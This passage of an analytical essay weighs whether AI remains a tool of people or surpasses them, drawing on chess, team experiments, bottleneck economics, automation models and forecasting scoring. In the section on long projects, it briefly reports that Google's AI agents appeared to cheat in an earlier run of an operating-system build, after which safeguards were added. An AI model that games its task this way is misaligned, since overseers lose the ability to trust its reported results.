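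Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the control problem is much easier if AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI. But that condition is the conclusion of the argument. If "taking up AI as a tool" already meant keeping it under control, they would be assuming part of what they want to prove. The argument works better if premise 3 is only that people can use AI, and control is treated as a separate question.

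### The person who copies the machine

The premise that people with AI do at least as well as AI alone is close to true by definition, because anyone who can see the AI's answer can submit it unchanged and get the same score. As section 1 noted, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that accepting the program's moves is about all a human can usefully do when teamed with a chess program.

The conclusion that "AI is not more intelligent than people acting with its help" then holds even for chess, because Stockfish can only tie with a schoolchild who copies its moves. By the same reasoning, a machine that discovered a cure for every cancer would be no better at medicine than a child who read its instructions aloud. In this sense, the conclusion is compatible with any degree of AI superiority over people acting without it.

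The premise isn't quite true by definition, because a person can copy the machine only if they have access to it and enough time to pass on its answer. They also need to recognise when to leave the answer alone, since someone who overrules a better player will do worse than that player.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for speed. They say that speed explains why machines dominate chess, but that most areas of life don't require fast reactions or long, rapid chains of calculation. Controlling a nuclear reactor is one of the few real-world tasks that do. Engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts, while people stay in charge of the plant.

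It is unclear how much this exception covers. A patient clerk could carry out any program by hand, so every advantage a program has over the clerk is in some sense an advantage of speed or memory. If the exception covers all such advantages, it covers everything. If it covers only split-second reactions, it leaves out many tasks on which machines have an obvious lead. Suppose a program reads 10,000 scientific papers overnight and finds two that contradict each other. The task doesn't require quick reflexes, but a researcher who read three papers a day would need about nine years to finish, and by then would have forgotten most of the first thousand.

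Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess, on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They predict that it won't do so at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Definitions can't settle whether these predictions are right, but evidence could refute them.

The tool view also needs a stronger version of premise 4 to have interesting implications for the future of human work. The stronger version is that people with AI do *better* than AI alone, and will continue to as AI improves. Copying the AI's output isn't enough for this, because people have to contribute something the AI lacks.

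### Whom the machine has to beat

The same program can be far ahead of some people and only level with others, as the table shows for Stockfish at winning chess games.

| Comparison group | What the group has | How Stockfish compares |
|---|---|---|
| One grandmaster | Memory, training and a few minutes a move | Far ahead |
| A team of grandmasters | The same, plus discussion and several hours a move | Almost certainly ahead |
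| Tens of thousands of experts | The computers and chess programs of 2010, and ten years to improve the programs | Unclear |
| One person with Stockfish | A copy of the same program on the same hardware | Level |

These verdicts are consistent with each other. The one on the group with 2010 technology is the most surprising, because a single grandmaster has no chance against Stockfish. But chess programs were already stronger than any human by 2010, so the experts would start with one and could spend a decade improving it. Giving people tools changes the comparison much more than adding people does, at least in a game where somebody has already built the right tool.

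Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Narayanan and Kapoor arises because they compare AI with different human baselines. Alexander asks whether anything could do better than evolved human brains without machines, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anything could do better than people who own the machines. Both answers are sensible, but neither rebuts the other because they address different questions.

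The right comparison depends on what someone has to decide. A patient in a village with no doctor wants to know whether the AI is better than the local pharmacist. A hospital that already uses AI and is considering taking radiologists off some scans has to compare the AI alone with the AI and a radiologist together. A historian who wants to know whether a machine discovered something new will compare its result with what people had managed before the machine existed. A government worried about losing control of an AI system has to compare that system with all the people who might try to stop it and whatever AI they have and trust.

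"People with AI" is ambiguous, because the AI might be the system under test, an older one or something much simpler. If it is the system under test, people can always tie by copying its output. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this in their prediction about forecasting and persuasion by comparing AI with trained humans, ideally in teams and with "simple automated tools". These people can't copy the frontier system because they don't have it, so AI can win or lose the comparison. That makes the prediction a much better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the general conclusion it accompanies.

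### Two definitions of far above human

Genewein and colleagues had to choose a row when they defined superintelligence, and the two definitions they considered, both mentioned in section 1, fall in different rows.

Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is the performance of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work, about what an entire specialised research field or a large corporation might manage in a decade. The comparison uses the best result the group could achieve, whether it comes from one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size. A superintelligence has to beat that result reliably on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Genewein and colleagues judge that 2010 technology would not be enough for the experts to build a superintelligence and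 have it do the work.

This standard has the advantage of staying fixed as AI improves, but nobody can run the contest. Researchers can only estimate what such a group would have achieved, for example by looking at problems that a whole field tried and failed to solve for decades.

The "human obsolescence" definition is the stricter of the two. It is met if adding a large group of people to the system changes almost nothing, even when those people can still use the AI.

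A group that can tell good work from bad can always discard the AI's work and submit its own, so the group and the AI together score at least as high as the group alone. If the AI makes the group obsolete, adding the group changes almost nothing, so the AI alone scores about as high as the two together. The AI must therefore score at least about as high as those same people working without it.

An AI can be far better than experts at a task and still benefit from their help. Suppose the experts score 60 on some difficult task, the AI scores 90, and the two together score 95. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly cite the 5-point gain from adding the experts as evidence that people remain useful, and Alexander could correctly cite the 30-point gap as evidence that AI has surpassed them.

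### The marginal human contribution

Those 5 points are the marginal human contribution, which is the score of human and AI together minus the score of the AI alone.

In many tasks the human accepts or overrules what the machine proposes, which makes the human's marginal contribution simple to calculate. Suppose a doctor works through 1,000 cases with a diagnostic program that would get 900 of them right by itself. The doctor overrules it 60 times, correcting 40 errors, introducing 15, and replacing one wrong answer with another in the remaining 5. Together they get 900 + 40 − 15 = 925 cases right, so the doctor's marginal contribution is 25 cases, or 2.5 percentage points. If the doctor had corrected 15 errors and introduced 40, the contribution would have been minus 2.5 points.

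A doctor who never overrules the program contributes zero. Premise 4 establishes only this tie, which the doctor can guarantee by copying the program's answers. The stronger version of the tool view requires the doctor's contribution to be positive and stay positive as the program improves. This gets harder because the doctor has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overrule by mistake. If the program gets 990 of 1,000 cases right, the doctor can improve only 10 answers and could make the other 990 worse.

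If a doctor alone gets 850 cases right, a program alone gets 900, and the two together get 925, then the program adds 75 cases to the doctor's score but the doctor adds only 25 to the program's. A product can therefore be very helpful to its users even if it would perform almost as well without them. Evidence that AI makes people more productive doesn't show how much the results depend on those people.

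The marginal human contribution depends on which people are involved. A toddler adds nothing to even a weak chess program, but that doesn't show the program is strong, which is why Genewein and colleagues specify a large group. The contribution also depends on the test. When a system already scores 99 out of 100, people can add at most one point, even if they would add a great deal on harder problems. Finally, the measure doesn't account for effort. The doctor reviewed 1,000 cases to improve 25, which is probably worthwhile for cancer but probably not for a minor condition such as ingrown toenails.

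In long projects, it may also be unclear where the human's work ends. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google claimed that a team of its AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900, with no human guidance or correction during the final run. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the "single prompt" had grown to many thousands of lines. After the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, the Google team added safeguards and started again. Google did not say how many attempts it made or whether anyone restarted the final run by hand, and it did not release the prompt or the code.

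An outsider can't tell whether people supplied a little of the result or most of the difficult part. That would require knowing what the agents could have built from a short description by someone who hadn't watched earlier attempts fail. Kapoor and Narayanan and their co-authors nevertheless counted the experiment as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can make progress on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. This is consistent with their original essay, which never predicted that capabilities would stall. But such progress makes it harder to believe that people will always have something to add, an idea that is most plausible when agents regularly get stuck.

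### Kevin Kelly's many kinds of mind

The technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a tool view by a different route. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, he argued that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but people don't consider squirrels more intelligent than humans. Kelly expects AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of thinking, many of them better than ours in some respect. He calls them "extra-human" rather than superhuman, and he thinks they will be valuable mainly because they differ from the thinking of the people who work with them.

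The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that machine and human intelligence can be meaningfully compared even if intelligence has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball requires running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, among other things. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the job than Felten because they are better at every one of these skills. Likewise, a machine that was better than people on every dimension of intelligence would be more intelligent than people, however much weight each dimension had.

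One reader replied that everyone knows what skills a centre fielder needs, but there is no agreed list for intelligence. That makes it hard to show that a machine leads on every dimension, since someone can always propose another. The difficulty doesn't make the phrase meaningless, because a machine that led on every skill anyone had thought to measure would plainly have surpassed people in a sense that matters.

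Kelly's argument about trade-offs is better. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a device that does many jobs usually does each of them worse than a device made for that job. He notes that different machines can beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but after 200 years of industry no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. If the same rule applies to thinking, a general AI will always lose to specialised ones.

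A general-purpose AI could lose to every specialised program and still beat people, who are also generalists with trade-offs of their own. Software also avoids some of the drawbacks of combining functions. A lorry carrying a crane, a lathe and a sewing machine would be slowed by their weight, whereas an AI agent can call a chess program when it needs one without becoming worse at translation.

Kelly's remaining argument is against "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells' own processes. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the limits on AI's power are largely external. It is a weaker argument against the claim that AI could outperform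 people, because human scientists face the same limits. Kelly said that he could be wrong about all of this and that the chance of a superhuman AI was greater than zero.

### Models as libraries and markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are a way for people to use information that other people have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. A model resembles writing, print or a library. It also resembles a market, because it reorganises information as well as storing it. A price sums up many facts about how people make and use a product, and buyers can act on it without knowing any of them. Similarly, a language model compresses a body of text into a form that people can query and rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly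 with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

This kind of dependence on human labour differs from needing people's help with the task at hand. The earlier applicants wrote their letters years ago, and the model can now write another without them. For someone who used to write cover letters for a living, the model has replaced the work even though it learned from it. Some AI systems also depend less on past human work. As Narayanan and Kapoor mention, AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, starting with little more than the rules.

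The account also allows for machines that outperform people. Markets process more information about supply and demand than any trader could, which is a large part of why societies use them. Farrell and colleagues suggest that large models could find patterns in human knowledge that no individual can see. But they deny that such models are agents, by which they mean systems that perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do these things, since brains do. In March 2025 they judged that all existing attempts were very far from doing so, and that making large models bigger would not produce such a system.

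Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi developed the position in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They describe language models as "coarse-grainings", summaries that keep the main features of something and drop the details. Developers train models to do well on average, which Farrell and Shalizi argue makes them do worse in rare situations, including anything truly new. If so, this limits performance, and the limit should be clearest in research, where the aim is to find what nobody has written down.

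Evidence from 2026 makes it hard to treat this as a limit on AI systems in general. Genewein and colleagues list, among the year's outputs, a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a formal language that lets a computer check each step. A system that generates many attempts and checks them automatically can discard the bad ones, so it needs to be right only occasionally, even though the model may still be weakest on unfamiliar problems, as Farrell and Shalizi say. The model's summary of past human work is then one component of a system that can go beyond that work. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that their focus on language models plays down other parts of AI, such as predicting how proteins fold.

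Their comparison with markets and bureaucracies is more useful on the question of control. People built markets for their own purposes, and nobody thinks a market has intentions. Yet Farrell and colleagues recall that before 2008 central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. A technology can consist entirely of human activity and usually serve human ends, but still do something that nobody involved wanted or foresaw.

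## Multiplying human labour and replacing it

The stronger version of the tool view predicts that people will keep contributing something AI lacks. Economists can state that prediction exactly, as a claim about how much the economy produces when people work less, and eventually not at all.

### Output when nobody works

Suppose the staff of a translation agency work L hours a day and translate A words an hour, so the agency's daily output is Y = A × L. Software that only multiplies labour might raise A tenfold or a thousandfold, but Y would still be zero if L were zero.

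If the software can translate without help, its output is a separate term in the equation: Y = A × L + B × M, where M is the number of hours the software runs and B is the number of words it translates in an hour. When L is zero, the agency still produces B × M. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the equation for a single kind of work as X = L + Q/α, where X is the work done, Q is the computing power devoted to it, and α is the computing power needed to do as much as one person. Computers can do the work without any people if α is finite, however large, but no amount of computing power can replace a person if α is infinite.

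Labour productivity, which is output divided by hours worked, doesn't show whether AI multiplies human labour or replaces it. Suppose a translation agency used to translate 100,000 words a day and now translates 1,000,000 with the same staff, so its productivity has risen tenfold. If a translator has to rework every sentence, the agency produces nothing when the staff stay at home, but if the software produces 900,000 of those words unaided, the agency still delivers 900,000. Brynjolfsson (2022) points out in *The Turing Trap* that labour productivity grows to infinity as the labour behind a given output falls towards zero. Even then, output could still stop when the last worker leaves.

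The informative test is to reduce human hours and measure how output changes. If the agency halves its hours, it delivers half as many words with software that only multiplies labour, but only 5 percent fewer with software that works unaided. Firms seldom run this experiment on purpose, but strikes, holidays and unstaffed night shifts create similar conditions. The test has to hold quality constant and last long enough for mistakes to accumulate, since a system that runs well unattended for a day might not do so for a month.

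### The bottleneck formula

Most projects mix work that a machine can speed up with work that only people can do. Suppose people have to do a share s of a project, and a machine does the rest m times faster than before. The project then takes s + (1 − s)/m of its original time, so the overall speedup is 1/(s + (1 − s)/m). This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to work out how much adding processors could speed up a program.

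| Human-only share of the original work | Gain if the rest is 10 times faster | Gain if the rest is 100 times faster | Gain if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20 percent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5 percent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |

When people have to do a fifth of the work, even an infinitely fast machine can't make the project more than five times faster. When they have to do a twentieth, the limit is 20 times. Having the machine do that last twentieth too matters more as machines improve. If the machine is 10 times faster than people, the project's speedup rises from 6.9 to 10 times, but if it is 100 times faster, the speedup rises from 16.8 to 100 times.

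*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, applies the formula to the stage in which engineers write a candidate design. If that stage takes 20 percent of a project, making it 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235. The 20 percent is an assumption, but the example shows how an AI tool can greatly speed up one task and have a much smaller effect on the overall schedule.

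The formula also explains why people can feel more necessary as machines take over more of the work. Suppose people do 20 percent of a project and a machine does the rest 20 times faster than people did. The project now takes 24 percent of its original time, and people's work takes up 20 of those 24 points, or 83 percent of the new total. Someone on the project could truthfully report that human judgement takes up most of the day, even though the machine does four fifths of the original work.

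In real projects, stages overlap, so an engineer can review one design while an AI agent prepares the next. If each project needs a person for a fifth of its duration, one person could keep five going at once, even if the agents work no faster than people. The limit is again five, but each project takes as long as before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents and assumes that the unfamiliar part of a job needs a person. Extra agents can't speed up that part, though they let people take on more routine problems in the same time. The paper's simulations confirm that this follows from its assumptions, but they don't test whether unfamiliar problems need people.

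The formula treats the human share as fixed, but better AI can reduce it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which better technology both raises the amount of research that a fixed stock of computers can do (efficiency) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do (capability). Efficiency brings research closer to its maximum gain, which capability raises. Cutting the human share from 20 to 10 percent, for instance, raises the maximum gain from fivefold to tenfold. A bottleneck therefore supports the tool view in the long run only if something keeps the human share above zero.

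### Tasks and jobs

Task-based models in economics explain where the human share comes from. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to workers or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (displacement), while new tasks that suit people draw labour back in (reinstatement). They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

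*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models a firm that uses a machine for a task when the machine produces more per dollar than a worker does. Suppose a clerk costs $20 an hour and processes 30 invoices in that time, or 1.5 per dollar, while a program costs $5 an hour and processes 10, or 2 per dollar. The firm will use the program even though it works at a third of the clerk's speed, so a machine can replace people long before it outperforms them.

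When a firm switches from workers to machines for a task, the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of American machines at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. They also calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the private sector would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain) by 2023. These figures come from a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms automated in which year, a measurement they call "heroic".

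A machine can take over one task without taking over the whole job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than then, and they earn more. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) attributes this to radiologists doing much more than reading scans, and he thinks that automating 75 percent of the tasks in a job can raise its pay. If all the tasks take equal time, the bottleneck formula implies that automating 75 percent of them would allow each radiologist to treat at most four times as many patients. Whether hospitals then hire more radiologists or fewer depends on how much more radiology they want. Brynjolfsson gives the example of jet engines, which let each pilot carry far more passengers an hour. Demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots rose too. Jones expects Uber drivers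 to fare worse, since a self-driving car takes over every task in their job.

Economists have a mixed record of predicting which tasks will be hard to automate. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) collects examples from some of the leading papers. A 2003 paper described driving as hard to automate, and a type of driverless car appeared two years later. A 2013 paper said the same of taking orders and waiting at tables, and that year two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 ordering tablets. A 2015 paper gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another example, and an app for that came out by the end of that year.

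Some of these reversals were only partial. The early driverless cars had little autonomy, and tablets can't carry plates to tables. But Susskind's explanation of the errors is persuasive. The economists assumed that a programmer has to write down the rules a person follows, which is impossible when the person can't say what they are. But a machine can follow different rules. For example, a program for diagnosing skin cancer compared each new picture with patterns in 129,450 earlier cases, so nobody had to explain how a dermatologist recognises a tumour. People's inability to explain how they do a task is therefore a poor reason to expect that machines won't take it over.

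### Weak links and full automation

The bottleneck argument extends to a whole economy if its tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti call the scarcest tasks "weak links". They combine the outputs of the tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. They set σ below 1. If every task but one has unlimited output, total output equals the output of the remaining task.

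*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, gives 0.2 as the value of σ for Jones's work. At that value, in an economy with two equally important tasks, an unlimited supply of one raises total output by only 19 percent if the supply of the other stays the same. If everyone who did the first task moves to the second and doubles its output, total output rises to about 2.4 times its original level. Computers fit this pattern. Jones points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

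Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI lets the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible in reality, and even in the model it occurs only when machines take over the last weak links.

The blog post objects that AI may be far more general than earlier machines. Jones relies on a century of data in which machines took over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, people would still do half of today's human tasks after 34 years. The blog post argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are gone. This is mathematically correct, because human labour cannot be a bottleneck when humans do none of the tasks. How quickly that could happen is unresolved. Past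 automation needed a separate invention for almost every task, and the historical rate is a good guide to the future only if AI also needs one for each task.

Restrepo asks what would happen if machines could eventually do everything. He assumes that α becomes finite for every kind of work and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if it must expand for the economy to keep growing, as with producing energy or advancing science, and "supplementary" if it can stay fixed without limiting that growth. His suggested examples of supplementary work are the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. He proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside machines.

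In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes Y = A × (Q + H). Q is the economy's total computing power, H is everyone's work measured by the computing power needed to replicate it, and A is output per unit of computing power. People still add to output, but the economy would produce A × Q even if H were zero. As Q grows and H doesn't, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

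That point is a long way off by Restrepo's figures. All the world's computers can perform at most about 10^21 operations a second, and estimates for one human brain run from 10^16 to 10^18. The computers therefore match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people. But the number of operations is a poor measure of skill, because a program can need far fewer than a brain does for the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

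Restrepo assumes, rather than shows, that α will become finite for everything. The hard case is work with a "human touch", where he argues that enough computing power can make up for the lack of one. He doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman diagnostic system just because it isn't a person. This is convincing for diagnosis, where people care mainly about the result, but less so for someone who wants to hear a human sing. No amount of computing power can supply that, because the singer's being human is part of what the customer is buying. Such work could keep people employed indefinitely even if machines needed no help with anything else.

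### The Turing Trap and the value of expertise

Brynjolfsson is concerned with who benefits from AI. He distinguishes automation, in which machines do what people already do, from augmentation, in which machines let people do things they couldn't do before. People who are indispensable to production can insist on a share of what it earns. If machines can replace them, they lose that bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology, and those in control have little reason to change the arrangement. He calls this the Turing Trap, after Turing's imitation game, and he thinks engineers, businesses and governments all have too much incentive to choose automation over augmentation.

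He also argues that automation is worth less than augmentation. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his time, from herding sheep to making pottery, the Greeks would have had unlimited leisure. But they would still have lived far worse than people do now, because most modern wealth comes from things that didn't exist then. About 60 percent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

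The thought experiment shows that new products matter more than cheaper pots, but it doesn't show that people have to make them. Daedalus's machines can do only the tasks that existed in their day. A machine that could also invent and manufacture medicines would provide the new products without human labour. As Brynjolfsson says, augmentation has been more valuable than automation for most of the past 200 years, but during that time no machine could take up a newly invented task by itself.

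Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, instead distinguish between tools that make human expertise more valuable and tools that make it unnecessary. They imagine two AI systems for aircraft maintenance. One uses cameras on a hard hat to give an untrained person instructions, such as which screw to turn. The other helps a trained mechanic diagnose faults, suggests which tests to run, and fills in the paperwork. An airline using the first system would still depend on labour to maintain its planes, but the workers would not need to understand aircraft. Evidence that a system "still needs people" should therefore include what expertise those people need.

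They expect AI to be better at collaborating than at automating in many fields, because an automatic system has to be nearly flawless, while an assistant can be useful even if it is often wrong. This is a good argument where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to spot, as in surgery. It is weaker where a computer can easily check the result or where the people now doing the work make many mistakes themselves. The invoice program, for example, only had to cost less per correct invoice than the clerk. The argument also weakens everywhere as systems become more reliable.

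### Comparative advantage

Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post that he republished with clarifications two years later, that people might keep their jobs even if machines did every task better. His argument rests on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less than others would have to, where what they give up is whatever else they could have done with the time.

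In Smith's example, one gigaflop of computing power can run either an AI doctor for an hour's appointment, which produces $1,000 of value, or an AI electrical engineer, which produces $2,000. A human doctor produces $200 in an appointment, a fifth as much as the AI doctor. With only one gigaflop available, she still keeps her job, because the best plan is for the AI to do the engineering while she sees the patient, for a total of $2,200. If the AI saw the patient, the total would be $1,000 plus whatever she could earn at something else, which Smith assumes is much less than $200.

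The argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. Smith thinks computing power could be such a limit, because human brains don't use any, but energy can't be, because people need it too. Horses were replaced because they needed resources that had other uses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once there were motor vehicles, the urban land and human effort needed to keep them were worth more elsewhere. Smith accepts that AI could in theory outbid people for energy, and he favours laws to prevent it.

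A comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law ensures a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* says that people could keep their advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of what they do now.

Smith's example shows how this could happen. The human doctor produces a fifth as much as the AI doctor, so a hospital could replace an hour of her work with a fifth of a gigaflop. At $2,000 a gigaflop, that would cost $400, which is more than her work is worth, so the hospital would keep her. If new data centres brought the price down to $500 a gigaflop, replacing her would cost $100, and the hospital would have no reason to pay her more than that.

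Smith answers that the price won't fall in this way. He argues that a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for computing power, so diverting it from those uses means giving up more and more value. In Restrepo's model the price settles at a constant level, which ties wages to a fixed amount while output keeps growing. People earn more on average than they did before AGI, but almost all the growth goes to the owners of computers. Restrepo also denies that people and machines would simply divide the work. An essential task done only by people would hold back everything else, so a large enough AI sector would take it on as well. Smith's conclusion holds only if the most valuable uses of computing keep getting more valuable indefinitely, and he gives little reason to expect that other than growing demand.

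Whichever of them is right about wages, employment is poor evidence that machines depend on people. The doctor in Smith's example has a secure job even though a machine would do it better without her. Decades of full employment would be compatible both with the view that AI is only a tool and with machines that surpassed people at everything.

### Teams of people and machines

Experiments on human-AI teams are better evidence because they can measure how people and AI perform separately and together. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was about 0.23 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

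In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. The marginal human contribution, the team's score minus the AI's, was minus 4 points. In another, which involved classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the team 90 percent, so the human contribution was 17 points. Across all the experiments, teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

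This pattern counts against the stronger version of the tool view, since AI overtakes people on more tasks as it improves. The likely reason for the pattern is that people who are better than the AI at a task can tell when it is wrong, while people who are worse often overrule it when it is right. But most of the experiments asked people to make a decision, such as whether something was real or fake, and teams did relatively better when the task was to create something. The AI systems were also much weaker than current ones, so the figures are out of date, although better AI does not by itself help people judge when to overrule it.

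Acemoglu and colleagues compare a good AI assistant to a stethoscope, which helps a doctor without having to be infallible. The comparison fits some uses of AI better than others. A stethoscope gives the doctor information and leaves the diagnosis to her, but the hotel-review program answered the same question people had to decide. They could therefore improve on its answers only by knowing when to disagree with it.

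In chess, computers first multiplied human skill and then largely replaced it. A 2005 online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had programs. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed their win to how skilfully they managed the machines. For some years people cited the result as proof that a human and a computer together would beat either one alone. The programs then improved until human partners had almost nothing to add. Partnerships in medicine or law might last much longer, because chess has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, but no one could have predicted from the 2005 result how soon human help would stop mattering in chess.

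### Software and AI research

No comparable experiment accompanied the port of Bun to Rust, which Genewein and colleagues credit to Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. Moving a program from one language to another suits AI agents well, because the old version specifies what the new one has to do and programmers can compare how the two behave. If, to take a hypothetical figure, people spent 200 hours directing and checking the work, that would come to 2,500 lines of code per human hour. The figure would be the same whether the port would have failed without those hours or only had a few more faults. Telling these cases apart would require another attempt with fewer human hours, or none.

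A company's output may also rise slowly, even when its agents write code at this rate, because it still organises everything else around human programmers. *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?*, another of Smith's posts, describes a similar delay with electricity. Edison built generating stations in 1881, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had tried replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor, which saved them little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they had given each workbench its own small motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of production. The new layout also created work for people, including machine operators and quality inspectors. A small effect of AI on a company's output today may therefore reflect how the company arranges its work more than what its machines could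 do.

AI research has drawn particular attention because automating it could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described the evidence as mixed. On one set of research engineering problems, agents did better than people at two-hour tasks but succeeded less often than people at eight-hour ones. Agents have improved since the report was published in February 2026, so the crossover point will have moved. The report also cautioned that such tests leave out difficulties researchers face, such as ambiguous goals and potentially long waits to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

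In the same report, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 percent that automated research would dramatically accelerate AI progress in the coming decade. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction, put it at 8 percent. The estimate rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on projects that take a month. It may have stayed low because the forecasters expected other bottlenecks to remain.

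*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, so a fixed number of human researchers limits progress as long as some tasks need them. It leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which could become a bottleneck even if no people were involved. Slow progress would then not be evidence that AI only multiplies human labour.

Genewein and colleagues expect that any cognitive tasks that still need people will become economic bottlenecks, which will add to the pressure to automate them. The bottleneck formula indicates how strong that pressure could be. If machines were 100 times faster than people, a laboratory that had automated all but 5 percent of its work would make its research another six times faster by automating the rest, even if the rest consisted of checking whether the results were right.

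## How far above humans a task lets anyone go: forecasting and persuasion

Automating the last of the human work can make a laboratory faster, but it can't make the results better than the task allows. The room above the human level is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no such gap, because a careful ten-year-old never loses and even the most powerful computer can only draw with her. The gap in chess is large, since programs already play far better than any person, and nobody knows how much better perfect play would be.

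People can also do a task badly and still be at its limit, so a poor human score doesn't show that a machine could do better. For example, neither a person nor a superintelligence calling a fair coin before the toss would be right more than half the time in the long run.

Forecasting world events falls between calling a coin toss and playing chess, and researchers disagree about where. Narayanan and Kapoor put it close to the coin toss. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already near that limit. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

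Scott Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but he wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) that he had thought about their prediction about forecasting longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He considers it a good test case. If AI stops at the level of the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, but if it keeps improving, they are probably wrong about those as well.

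Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. They also don't say how large a lead would be "meaningful".

### The error that no forecaster can remove

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and a common way to grade them is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

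Suppose an event has a true chance p of happening and a forecaster says q. The score will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

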